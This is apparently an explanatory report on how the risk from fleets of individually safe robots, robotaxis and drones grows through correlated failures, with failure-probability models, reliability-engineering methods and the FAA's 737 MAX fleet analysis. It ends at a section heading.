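# Fleet-level risk from robots and autonomous vehicles that are each individually safe

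## What it means for a robot, and for a fleet, to be safe

Fleet-level risk is the probability and size of the harm that a group of robots or automated vehicles does as a whole, including harm that depends on how many fail at the same time. Engineers and regulators mostly judge these machines individually. For example, a driverless car that reaches roadworks its software cannot interpret slows, stops and switches on its hazard lights. By the usual standards this is the right outcome, because a stationary car is much less likely to injure someone than one that drives on regardless. If a hundred cars from the same company stop in the same district within a few minutes for the same reason, each stop is still right by those standards. But the cars hold up buses and block an ambulance, and the staff who could have helped one car have a hundred to deal with. It is an open question how far a safety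 judgment about one car applies to a hundred, and the same question arises for warehouse robots, delivery drones and humanoids.

In this report, a unit is one physical machine that senses and acts under software control, such as a car, a drone, a warehouse robot or a humanoid. A fleet is a set of units that share software, services, an operator or a workspace, and any one of these is enough. Two companies' robots in the same warehouse aisle are a fleet, and so are a thousand cars in different cities that run the same version of a program.

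### How engineers show that one unit is safe

In engineering, a system can usually be called safe even if some risk remains. ISO 26262, the main international standard for malfunctions in the electronics of road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes how the car industry tends to apply this definition. Engineers list the hazards (potential sources of harm), estimate the risk of each, and add safeguards until no single hazard carries an unreasonable risk, at which point they deem the system safe. The structured argument that ties the evidence together is called a safety case.

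Engineers turn the hazard list into per-unit limits, which are safety requirements they state and test for one unit, such as a maximum force, a following distance or a failure rate per hour. The simplest example is an industrial robot arm that works beside people without a fence, where the hazard is that the arm hits or traps someone. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, distinguishes transient contact, which pushes a body part that can still move away, from quasi-static contact, which clamps it. For clamped hands and fingers, the limit in the robot standard ISO 10218-2:2025 is 140 newtons, about the weight of a 14-kilogram load. The annex containing this figure is informative, not binding, but Robotiq's *Compliance of the Hand-E Gripper with ISO 10218-2:2025* describes it as the industry's adopted benchmark. Such limits come from experiments on people. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*,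 from the German statutory accident insurers, describes a project with the University of Mainz that used a small plunger to find the thresholds at which pressure becomes painful.

Safety standards use different measures for a driverless car's electronics and its driving. ISO 26262 sets target failure rates for the electronics, and the target for the most critical functions is less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours of operation. The draft UN regulation of January 2026 requires an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026). Manufacturers must also run audited safety management systems and monitor their vehicles' performance after deployment, according to UN News (2026).

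Small drones have limits on height, speed and place. Current US rules for small commercial drones limit height to 400 feet (about 120 metres) above the ground in most situations and speed to 100 miles an hour. Manufacturers also usually program the drone to climb to a preset height, fly back to its launch point and land if the radio link to the pilot drops.

The legal term for a driverless car's fallback is the minimal risk condition. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* rules, which the state adopted in April 2026, define it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. UN documents use the term "mitigated risk condition". Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes it as a full stop with the parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights, and lets the way the vehicle reaches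 that stop depend on the situation and the vehicle's capabilities.

California's definition mentions only the risk of a crash, not the effect on people waiting behind the car. The draft UN reporting rules had a similar gap when the engineering body SAE commented on them in April 2026. Manufacturers would have had to report a failure to reach the stopped condition but, as SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out, not a stop in an unsafe place or a conflict with other traffic on the way there. For example, they would not have had to report that a car had stopped across the doors of a fire station.

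The fire-station case is invented, but it resembles real incidents. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department's count later rose to 74. Koopman and Widen, who cite these figures, add that none of the incidents was definitively shown to have harmed anyone. The incidents do show that a stop can lower the risk of a crash while raising another risk for people who are nowhere near the car. Koopman and Widen call this being "narrowly safe".

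### Fleet-level risk and failures with a shared cause

The failure rate of one unit determines the average number of failures in a fleet, but not how they cluster. Suppose each car in a city's fleet of a hundred has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping in traffic on any given day. If the cars fail independently, the city has a stranded car about every ten days, and one tow truck is enough. If they fail only when something affects all of them at once, the city goes a thousand days on average without a stranded car, then has a hundred in one afternoon. Each car has the same failure rate in both cases, so no amount of testing on a single car could distinguish them.

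This is why the definition of fleet-level risk includes the number of units that fail at once. Harm need not be proportional to that number. Ten lanes blocked at once around a hospital can stop ambulances from reaching it, while ten blockages spread over ten months are a nuisance. Koopman and Widen propose changing the standard definition of risk to cover the probability of a loss "or pattern of losses", expressly including correlated losses.

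A common-cause failure occurs when one shared cause makes several units fail within a short time. If the units also fail in the same way, it is a common-mode failure as well. Suppose a blackout hits part of a city. One car halts at a junction where the traffic lights are dead, another loses its data connection and pulls over, and a third cannot charge at its depot and runs out of power on the road. This is a common-cause failure with three different modes. If instead every car in the fleet runs software that makes it stop at dead traffic lights and wait for advice, each car that reaches such a junction gets stuck there, and the failure is common-mode. Engineers do not always distinguish the two terms, but the difference matters in practice. One software fix or control-room instruction might free every car in the common-mode case, while the mixed case needs a data link, a charger and some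 help at a junction. However, identical failures tend to cluster in the same kind of place, in this case junctions. The beta factor is the fraction of a unit's failure probability that comes from causes affecting all units together.

### What a per-unit limit takes for granted

A safety limit on an individual machine protects people only under certain background conditions. The people who write such limits seldom state these conditions, because they nearly always hold for a single machine.

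A unit's safety depends on other units behaving normally. A following distance is long enough if the vehicle in front brakes as vehicles usually do. The 140-newton limit applies to one arm. If two arms press the same hand against a table, each can stay just under its limit while the hand bears almost 280 newtons, and each arm would still pass a test on its own.

Help must be available to a car that stops in a traffic lane, because the stop is tolerable for only a few minutes. That help often comes from a remote assistant, whom the California DMV defines as a person outside the vehicle who can give it information or advice so that it can continue, or alert it to the need to fall back to a stop. The safety case that manufacturers submit to the DMV must describe response times and the average and maximum delay on the communication link. But response times on an ordinary day are a poor guide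 to response times when many cars need help at once. If a hundred cars stop together and no further requests arrive, ten assistants who need two minutes per car will take twenty minutes to clear them. The last car will wait all twenty minutes even though every assistant works at the normal pace.

The hazard-by-hazard method also assumes that failures come one at a time. Koopman and Widen observe that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require examining how the risks from unrelated hazards affect one another, or calculating the system's net risk. UL 4600, a safety standard written specifically for autonomous vehicles, highly recommends summing the risks, but the sum is for the "item", which normally means a vehicle.

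A careful engineer could plausibly read "item" to include the fleet, since Koopman and Widen already take it to include the support systems that a vehicle depends on while it runs. They argue that the standard should state the wider meaning outright, because companies interested mainly in compliance have a strong incentive to choose whichever reading costs least. No survey of actual safety cases backs this up, but the incentive probably exists. California has moved a little way toward the wider meaning. Its description of a safety case lists expected fleet size among the things that a manufacturer may include, though the manufacturer must still show that the automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk.

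### How the assumptions break

A shared defect undermines the assumption that other units behave normally, and often the assumption that only one unit fails at a time. Units that run the same software have the same faults. A fault can lie dormant for years until a trigger, such as a blackout or an unusual road layout, turns it into a failure. Koopman and Widen give the example of training data with too few people in yellow clothing, which might leave a car unable to recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. Every car in the fleet would have the same defect, so a second car coming along behind the first is no safeguard. Whether the cars fail at the same time depends on the trigger. Failures triggered by workers in yellow would be scattered across months, while a storm or a faulty map update reaches many cars in the same hour.

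Units with no defects can also fail together when they lose a service they all depend on. In 2023 a line of robotaxis stopped on a San Francisco street unconnected with a nearby concert. The explanation given at the time, which Koopman and Widen cite, was that the concert crowd had overloaded the mobile phone network. Further stoppages followed in San Francisco and in Wuhan. Warehouse robots also share services. Amazon coordinates its robots' movements with an AI model called DeepFleet, which cuts their travel time by 10%, according to Quartz's *Amazon now has 1 million robots*. The saving comes from planning many robots' routes together, which also makes those robots dependent on one planner.

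A fallback that works well for one unit can cause problems when many units use it at once, because they compete for limited road space, landing space or human attention. If interference cuts the radio link to fifty drones that took off from the same yard, the return procedure sends all fifty back to that yard, quite possibly at the same preset height. Koopman and Widen address one version of this problem by suggesting that a robotaxi should avoid a road where an earlier one has got stuck.

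A mild form of crowding already occurs in warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan robot arm takes goods from shelves that mobile robots carry to it, and passes the job to a person when it cannot do it. Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) reports that in the first three months of 2025 about 19.4% of requests went to people because the system could not plan the pick. Nobody is harmed when this happens, but the shelf has to make an extra trip across a floor that other robots are using, which adds traffic that does not appear in the arm's record.

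The remaining way is interaction, in which units that each obey their own limits together produce a bad result. If each car in a line brakes slightly harder than the one in front, traffic further back can come to a halt, even though the first car only slowed and every car kept its permitted distance. Among robots the results could be worse. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the risks from AI systems that sense and act in the physical world, gives the hypothetical example of a swarm that gets caught in a physical logjam and runs people over while trying to free itself.

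Real events can cross these divisions. A blackout can trigger a software defect, take down the network and fill the streets with stopped cars, and each of these problems makes the others harder to fix.

### How large fleets are in late 2026

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has about 4,000 cars and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, DiMauro (2026) reported in October in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) reports that the service operates in 15 US cities and that Waymo aims to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026. At the same failure rate per car, a larger fleet has more failures. If each car runs for 15 hours a day, 4,000 cars accumulate about 22 million hours a year, and a failure that occurs once in 100 million hours would happen every four or five years. With 20,000 cars, it would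 happen roughly once a year.

For crowding, local fleet sizes matter more than the national total. Waymo does not publish them, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites a Bloomberg breakdown from around the start of September that lists more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. Dividing these by the service areas in the same breakdown gives very roughly three cars per square kilometre in Los Angeles, between one and two in San Francisco, and about one for every two square kilometres in Phoenix. The largest local fleet is therefore not the densest, and cars bunch more tightly than these averages downtown or outside a stadium.

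Warehouse fleets are hundreds of times larger. Amazon has deployed more than a million robots alongside some 1.5 million workers (Wilkins, 2026, *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots*). Most of them move goods, and only a few thousand are arms that handle individual items or parcels, according to Huxiu's account of an interview with Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon's robotics business. Amazon expects to more than double the number of arms during 2026. The robots are spread over many buildings, so a jam on one floor stays there, but a fault in software that the buildings share would not be confined to one floor.

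## The probability that many units fail at once

The day-to-day variation in a fleet's number of failures depends on how strongly the failures are correlated, and elementary probability gives an exact formula for that variation.

Let N be the number of units and p the probability that each unit fails on a given day. Each unit gets a score of 1 if it fails that day and 0 if it does not, so the number of failures, K, is the sum of the scores. Each score has mean p, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means even when the scores are linked, so the mean of K is Np.

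The variance of K, which is the average squared distance from the mean, does depend on the links. A single score has variance p(1 − p). The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of units. There are N(N − 1) such pairs, and each covariance is r × p(1 − p), where r is the correlation between two units' failures: 0 if the failures are unrelated, 1 if the two units always fail together. Adding the parts gives

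Var(K) = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1) × r × p(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

If some pairs are more closely linked than others, r is the average over all pairs.

Because N − 1 multiplies r, a correlation too weak to notice between two machines can account for most of the variance in a large fleet's daily failures. Suppose r = 0.01 and each car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day. When one car fails, the chance that another particular car fails the same day is about 1%, a hundred times the usual figure. Even so, an engineer testing two cars side by side would almost never see both fail on the same day. In a fleet of 1,000, the same correlation makes the variance 11 times what it would be if failures were independent. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance, and roughly the size of a typical swing) is about 3.3 times as large.

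Increasing the size of the fleet reduces the variance in the fraction that fails, but only down to a limit. That fraction, K/N, has variance p(1 − p)[(1 − r)/N + r]. As N grows, the (1 − r)/N term shrinks toward zero and the r term stays the same. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) makes the same split for AI models trading in a simulated market, and calls the constant part a floor. With r = 0.01, the shrinking term falls below the floor at about 100 units, so a fleet of ordinary commercial size already has most of the reduction in variance that a larger fleet can provide.

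### The common-shock model

The variance measures the spread but does not give the chance that, for example, 100 units stop on the same day. Calculating that requires a model of how failures coincide. The simplest is the common-shock, or beta factor, model. Each unit fails on a given day with probability p, and a fraction β (beta) of that probability comes from shocks that stop every unit. A shock therefore occurs with probability βp each day. On a day without a shock, each unit fails independently with probability very close to (1 − β)p. The correlation r between any two units' failures is β(1 − p)/(1 − βp), which is almost equal to β when p is small.

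*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) uses a closely related model for teams of AI agents that vote on an answer. With some probability, all the agents share one outcome, right or wrong, and otherwise each is right or wrong independently. The correlation between any two agents equals that probability.

If each unit in a fleet of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, each fails about once in 27 years and the fleet averages 0.1 failures a day, whatever β is. If the failures are independent, two or more happen on the same day about once in seven months, and the probability of exactly 100 on one day is about 6 × 10⁻²⁶¹. With β = 0.01, a shock that stops all 1,000 units has a probability of one in a million each day, so it happens about once in 2,700 years. With β = 0.1, it happens about once in 270 years. In that time the fleet has about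 10,000 failures, of which about 9,000 are spread over many days and 1,000 happen on one day.

The interval of 270 years applies to a single fleet of very reliable units. If each unit fails on one day in 1,000, the interval drops to 27 years, and among ten such fleets with unrelated shocks, a total stoppage would occur about every three years. In this model, the size of the fleet does not affect the interval, so a company that grows from 4,000 cars to 20,000 has shocks as often as before, but each one stops five times as many cars.

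No one can estimate β from a single car's log, however long it is. The log will show random failures on one day in 10,000 whether β is 0, 0.1 or 1, because β affects only whether other cars fail on the same day. A mechanic who inspects the failed car may learn more, since a fault in its code is present in every copy of that code.

Comparing many cars over the same days gives information about β, but slowly. The example fleet would have about 365 failures in ten years. The chance of a shock in that time is under 4% if β = 0.1 and under 0.4% if β = 0.01, so a decade without a mass stoppage is likely in either case and is little evidence for one value over the other.

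### From pairs of generators to a thousand cars

Engineers developed the beta factor, the share of a part's failures that come from causes that also disable its backup, for redundant parts in nuclear plants. Suppose a plant has two emergency generators, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. If 5% of each generator's failures come from shared causes, such as contaminated fuel, both fail about six times in 10,000, so the backup gives much less protection than it appears to. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the probability of such failures by a method that critics found very weak. The engineer Karl Fleming introduced the beta factor model in the same year.

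Analysts set β by expert judgment, by checklist or from observed failures, according to *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand's lectures on reliability engineering. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics such as physical separation, design diversity, staff competence, and temperature and humidity control. Each "yes" adds to a score, and a table converts the score into a β. The result is between 0.5% and 5% for decision logic, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for final elements such as valves. The fleet example uses the lowest and highest values for sensors.

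Those ranges suit safety systems with a few redundant channels, and a fleet could well fall outside them. Rausand separates the root cause, which explains why one item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several did. He notes that looking for coupling factors amounts to looking for similarities in design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. The cars in a robotaxi fleet share nearly all of these except location. Their similarities suggest a higher β than the checklist can produce, while the distance between them suggests a lower one.

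The value of β also depends on how close together failures have to be to count as one event. Rausand gives the example of gas detectors in a humid room. The humidity makes all of them more likely to fail, but one may fail long after another. A month may be a sensible window for pumps that a plant tests every month, while an hour may be better for cars blocking streets.

The nuclear industry has decades of records and still finds the estimates difficult. Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause failures for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, report that it has 164 events for 1997–2001, about 33 a year, but only 13 for 2017–2020, about 3 a year. Every part in the group failed in only two of those 13 events. Fewer failures are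 good for the plants but give analysts less data for their estimates, and Ma and colleagues suggest that analysts may need a new method.

The database also covers each reactor separately. Some risk models apply its figures to generators or pumps at neighbouring reactors, and Ma and colleagues describe a concern that this overstates the risk, because equipment at different reactors is probably less tightly coupled. NRC staff have also warned that uncertainty about links between reactors, and about which parts belong in one group, can lead to overestimates. Applying the method to thousands of cars is much more doubtful than applying it to two reactors on one site. It is unclear whether the method would overestimate or underestimate the risk for cars, because they share software more completely than most pumps share anything, but a local flood reaches only some of them.

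Analysts can avoid part of the difficulty by not trying to put every shared cause into β. Ma and colleagues separate two kinds of digital failure in a reactor: redundant copies of software failing together, and one digital system failing and disabling the equipment that depends on it. They treat the second kind as a dependency that belongs explicitly in the risk model. Fleet analysts could do the same with a mobile network or a route planner by estimating how often it fails and listing the units that need it. β would then cover only the shared causes that nobody has identified.

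### Models that allow partial failures

In the beta factor model, a shock stops either every unit or none. This is harmless with two generators, because any failure of more than one is a failure of both. With 1,000 cars, the model allows between 2 and 999 to fail at once only by coincidence, so it cannot represent a blackout that stops 300.

The alpha-factor model, which US reactor analysts commonly use, does allow such events. For a group of m parts, the factor α_k is the share of failure events in which exactly k parts fail:

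α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m),

where n_k is the number of events with k failures. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues give an α_2 of about 1.1%, so roughly one event in 90 disables two pumps. The figure depends heavily on the cause. For design errors it is 1.5%, for human errors 1.9%, and for environmental causes such as fire or extreme temperature 3.5%. If fleets follow a similar pattern, an average over all causes would understate the danger from storms and blackouts.

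Alpha factors are fractions of failure events, whereas β is a fraction of failed units, and the two can differ greatly in a large fleet. With β = 0.1, the example fleet has about 9,000 single failures for every shock, so the alpha factor for a total stoppage is about 0.01%, although shocks account for 10% of all failed units. Confusing the two would give an error of nearly a factor of a thousand. The alpha-factor model also has 999 free parameters for a fleet of 1,000, and no operator has the data to estimate them without grouping event sizes.

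The binomial failure rate model has far fewer parameters. Shocks arrive at some average rate, and in each shock every unit fails with the same probability c, independently of the others. Analysts often add a separate rate for shocks that stop every unit. The table shows the effect of changing only c in the example fleet with β = 0.1. In every row the fleet has 0.1 expected failures a day, and a tenth of them come from shocks.

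| Probability that a unit fails in a shock (c) | Time between shocks | Average number of units stopped | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 270 years | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 55 years | 200 | 0.02 |
| 2% | 5.5 years | 20 | 0.002 |

If 100 stopped cars are enough to paralyse a district, the fleet with c = 20% reaches that point every 55 years, rather than every 270 as the beta factor model predicts. The model thus exaggerates the size of a shock but can make serious ones look too rare. The correlation alone does not determine the size or frequency of shocks either. A fleet with β = 0.02 and shocks that stop all 1,000 units has the same correlation (0.02), and hence the same variance, as the fleet in the middle row, but its shocks come only once in about 1,400 years.

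A weakness of the binomial model is that it assumes units fail independently once a shock has arrived. In a real blackout, nearly every car in the district without power might stop and none elsewhere. The number stopped would then depend on where the power went out and how many cars were there, and it could vary much more than the model allows. A fleet operator would do better to count the cars that each plausible trigger could affect than to choose a single c for all triggers.

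### Whether correlation matters if the average stays the same

The expected number of failures is 0.1 a day for every value of β, so correlation is harmless if harm adds up unit by unit. Suppose each failed delivery drone ruins a parcel worth $50. The average loss is $5 a day with or without shocks, and a company that can absorb a $50,000 loss on one bad day has little reason to care whether failures are correlated. Correlation can even reduce harm. Five cars stuck in one narrow street do less damage than five cars stuck in five different streets, because the first car already blocks the street and the others add little.

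The argument fails when help is limited. Suppose a city has ten tow crews and each needs an hour per car. A thousand cars that break down on separate days are stranded for 1,000 car-hours in total. If they all break down together, the crews clear ten an hour, so the last ten are stranded for 100 hours each and the total is 50,500 car-hours. In the example fleet, the average number of failures is the same whether or not they are independent, but the expected stranded time rises from about 0.1 car-hours a day with independent failures to 0.15 with β = 0.01 and 0.6 with β = 0.1.

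This is because total waiting time in a long queue grows roughly with the square of the number of failures, K. The average of K² is the variance plus the square of the mean, so expected harm depends on the variance. If harm followed the square from the first failure, it would be about 10 times as high with β = 0.01 as with independent failures, and about 92 times as high with β = 0.1. The real multiples are well below these because crews can handle the first few cars without delay. The calculation also assumes that an hour of blockage does the same damage on any day, which is optimistic because stranded cars could also delay the tow trucks.

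Many societies also give disasters extra weight. Under Dutch guideline values for hazardous plants, an accident that kills ten times as many people should be a hundred times less likely. Aviation authorities assess some defects by the risk to a whole fleet of aircraft as well as per flight. This extra weight is partly a value judgment. Someone who thinks a hundred deaths in separate accidents are as bad as a hundred in one can consistently reject it, but would still have to count the queues, overloaded hospitals and other harm from failures happening together.

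The assumption that the average stays fixed comes partly from the model. Rausand criticises the beta factor model because it holds the total failure rate constant, so reducing β automatically raises the rate of independent failures. In practice, when engineers remove a software defect from every car, they reduce shared failures without changing independent ones, so the total falls. The C-factor model avoids this problem by expressing shared failures as a fraction of independent ones. Comparing fleets at equal p isolates the effect of correlation but underestimates the benefit of removing a shared cause.

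### A loss that growth does not dilute

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) gives illustrative money figures for the floor. Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve System, study fleets of AI agents that take actions such as transferring money. They simulate 500,000 customer sessions, each with 12 steps at which an agent could do harm. About 3% of sessions are attacked, which makes the agent more likely to do damage and the damage harder to undo.

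Attacks cluster because all sessions share a random factor, F. Each session's score is √0.55 × F + √0.45 × ε, where ε is a random factor particular to that session, and an attack occurs when the score falls below a threshold. Unlike the beta factor model, this produces shocks of every size. The chance of an attack on a session is about 0.25% when F is average, 28% when F is two standard deviations below average and 70% when it is three below.

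At the 99% level, roughly the worst case in a hundred, a single agent needs $2,245 in reserves or equivalent safeguards to cover its recoverable losses. With 256 independent agents, the figure falls to $153 per agent because their large losses seldom coincide, and it approaches the expected loss of $59 as the fleet grows. With 256 agents that share one model, the figure levels off at $782 per agent.

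Nagaraj and Lee chose their parameters for illustration, so the fivefold gap between $153 and $782 is not a forecast. Any lasting correlation produces a floor, whatever the parameters. But they go too far in writing that a fleet with a shared model gets essentially no benefit from diversification. By their own figures, each agent in such a fleet needs only about a third as much as a lone agent.

They also raised the correlation setting from 0.55 to 0.80 and checked the results against single-session limits. Every limit that had held before still held. The extra risk appeared only in the fleet's total losses, much as β does not appear in a single car's log.

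Even a fleet-wide measure can miss the risk if it covers the wrong part of the distribution. In the 1,000-unit example, the 99th-percentile day has one failure whether β is 0 or 0.1, because shocks are much rarer than one day in a hundred. Nagaraj and Lee prefer expected shortfall, the average of all outcomes beyond a chosen percentile. For the worst 1% of days in the example, expected shortfall rises from about 1.5 failures when β is 0 to 2.4 when β is 0.1.

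The calculation of the floor applies to cars and warehouse robots as well as to bank software, because it doesn't depend on what fails. Nagaraj and Lee's observation that risk grows faster than the fleet once human oversight is saturated also applies. Oversight of robotaxis would be saturated when the remote assistants have more calls than they can answer.

The idea of financial reserves applies less well to fleets. A bank can use the same dollar against any loss. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent reserve, because their harms have no common unit, one safeguard cannot replace another, and some kinds of damage cannot be reversed. The objection is stronger for machines on the street. Money can compensate an injured pedestrian but cannot undo the injury, and a spare tow truck in Phoenix cannot clear a stalled vehicle in San Francisco.

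The shared cause in the simulation is also different, because it is an attacker who can adapt to defences. Past frequencies are a better guide to blackouts, storms and roadworks, which do not adapt, although hackers could also attack a robot fleet. Distance also gives robots and cars some protection. A flood in one city leaves cars in other cities running, whereas a malicious input can reach every copy of an AI agent through the internet. Distance does not protect against a faulty update that every car installs overnight.

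## How aviation and nuclear power judge fleets and multi-reactor sites

Aviation and nuclear power already have methods for assessing the combined risk from many machines. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates how many people a defect would kill across all the aircraft that have it. Nuclear analysts estimate how often one event would wreck two reactors on the same site. The aviation method accounts for fleet size and the nuclear method accounts for simultaneous failure, but neither accounts for both.

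### Individual risk and fleet risk in aviation

FAA engineers use the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, or TARAM, to assess faults found in airliners already in service. Before the agency introduced the method in 2011, its engineers relied mainly on judgment for everything except engines, according to the FAA's draft policy statement *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*. A draft revision of the *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* gives separate formulas for the risk to one person and the risk across the whole fleet.

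Individual risk is the probability, per flight hour, that the fault kills a given person on board:

individual risk = F × CP × FIR

F is the number of times the fault occurs per flight hour. CP, the conditional probability, is the chance that the fault leads to a particular accident, such as an uncontrolled crash. FIR, the fatal injury ratio, is the number of people such an accident kills divided by the number on board. The death count includes people on the ground, so the ratio can exceed 1.

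Total uncorrected fleet risk is the number of deaths to expect over the remaining life of all the affected aircraft if the FAA does not order a fix:

total uncorrected fleet risk = F × U × T × N × CP × FIR × EO

U is the hours each aircraft flies per day, T the number of days, N the number of aircraft and EO (exposed occupants) the average number of people on board. N includes aircraft not yet built, unless the manufacturer plans to correct the fault in production. For parts that wear out, analysts replace F × U × T × N with a forecast of how many aircraft will develop the defect, multiplied by the chance that nobody finds it in time.

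Individual risk doesn't depend on fleet size, so a fault can meet the individual guideline and exceed the fleet guideline, or the reverse. Suppose a fault has an individual risk of one in a billion per flight hour, a hundredth of the FAA's guideline. If 1,000 aircraft with 150 people on board each fly eight hours a day for 30 years, the fault can be expected to kill about 13 people, four times the fleet guideline. With 100 aircraft, the expected number of deaths falls to 1.3, which is within the guideline. In contrast, one old aircraft with a year of service left and an individual risk of one in a million per hour has only about 0.4 expected deaths, well within the fleet guideline, but its passengers face ten times the individual guideline.

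For aircraft that carry fewer than 150 people, analysts leave out EO and count "weighted events", in which a crash that kills half the people on board counts as 0.5. Otherwise small aircraft could crash more often before reaching the same number of deaths. The FAA uses these guideline values:

| Measure | Guideline | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncorrected fleet risk | 3 deaths or 0.02 weighted events | Helps decide whether the fault is a safety issue |
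| Uncorrected individual risk | 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | Helps decide whether the fault is a safety issue |
| Fleet risk until the fix is in place | 3 deaths or 0.02 weighted events; 1 death or 0.0067 if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident | Limits the time allowed for the fix |
| Individual risk until the fix is in place | 10⁻⁶ per flight hour | Above this, consider urgent action and minimise passenger flights |
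| Individual risk until the fix is in place | 10⁻⁵ per flight hour | Above this, no commercial passenger flights for any period |

These values are not binding. A review board weighs them with other evidence and can recommend an airworthiness directive. Like a vehicle recall, a directive covers every affected machine. Engineers also prioritize faults by the number of deaths expected from each over the next 90 days.

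Because TARAM's fleet risk is an expected value, it does not show whether accidents would happen together. The same is true of the average number of failures in a fleet of cars.

### The 737 MAX analysis

The best-known use of TARAM followed the October 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX. A faulty sensor had led the flight-control software, MCAS, to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly, and every 737 MAX had the same software. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive telling airlines to remind pilots how to recover, but the directive did not mention MCAS, according to FlightGlobal.

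The FAA completed its fleet analysis on 3 December. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the analysis assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, a 30-year life, and one crew in 100 failing to respond correctly to a false MCAS activation. The FAA estimated that, even with the directive in force, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths if Boeing left the software unchanged. The fatal injury ratio was 1.05, which allows for five deaths on the ground for every 100 on board.

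If a false activation caused a crash whenever the crew failed to handle it, 15 crashes at a 1% failure rate imply about 1,500 false activations. The projected number of crashes is proportional to the failure rate, so it would be 150 if one crew in ten failed.

The expected deaths were nearly a thousand times the fleet guideline, but the risk averaged over all flights was below the individual guideline. If every aircraft flew eight hours a day for 30 years, the fleet would fly about 420 million hours and have one crash per 28 million hours, which is about a third of the individual guideline. The handbook does allow analysts to use a higher figure for a group of unusually risky flights.

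### Why the aircraft kept flying

A fault that exceeds the lifetime guideline needs correcting, and the FAA had already decided that MCAS needed a redesign. Whether aircraft can fly in the meantime depends on the interim measures. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. The agency's review form appears to list 2.01 expected deaths before the fix, below the guideline of 3, but the copy published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2020) is a poor scan. If that reading is right, the MAX passed the interim test but would have failed the draft handbook's stricter guideline of 1 death for preventing a second catastrophic airline accident.

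The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, testified that agency officials had thought the November directive was enough for the time being, according to AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019). Boeing considered the timetable for the fix consistent with the FAA's analysis and its own. Dickson also told the hearing that the FAA had not known the root cause of the first crash. But in later written answers, which the House Transportation Committee quotes, he said the agency had known that a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down. Uncertainty about the cause therefore explains little of the decision, which was based mainly on confidence in pilots.

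That confidence had a weak basis. The FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 would react successfully within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). One of Boeing's test pilots had taken longer in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this result with the FAA.

Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, raising the death toll from the two crashes to 346. China, Britain, France, Germany and other countries grounded the aircraft within two days. On 12 March the FAA still saw no basis for grounding it, but it did so the next day, and a new TARAM analysis supported the decision.

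The second crash was strong evidence that the December figures were too optimistic. They imply roughly one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. Even if all 387 aircraft had been flying since the November directive, they would have accumulated only about 130 aircraft-years, which gives about a 1.4% chance of a crash. If the average aircraft flew for only half of the assumed 30 years, the chance would still have been under 3%.

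The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) identified several weaknesses in TARAM and the FAA's use of it. TARAM had no proper way to assess how reliably crews would act in a given situation, whereas nuclear and space analysts have formal methods for estimating human error. The FAA compared single best estimates with the guidelines and did not fully account for uncertainty. It also had no documented independent review of the results and no guidance on when or how to add up the risks from several faults in the same aircraft type. The hazard-by-hazard approach to car safety has a similar gap, since many small risks can each pass.

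The FAA also treated common-cause failure as a yes-or-no question. A "yes" could be enough for the review board to call a condition unsafe, but TARAM did not calculate the likelihood or consequences of such a failure. The National Academies recommended that the agency evaluate the numerical methods that nuclear analysts use.

The draft handbook addresses some of this criticism. It recommends recalculating the risk with high and low values for uncertain inputs, particularly human reliability. But it discourages setting all the inputs to their high values at once, and it still has no formula for common-cause failure.

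### From one reactor to a whole site

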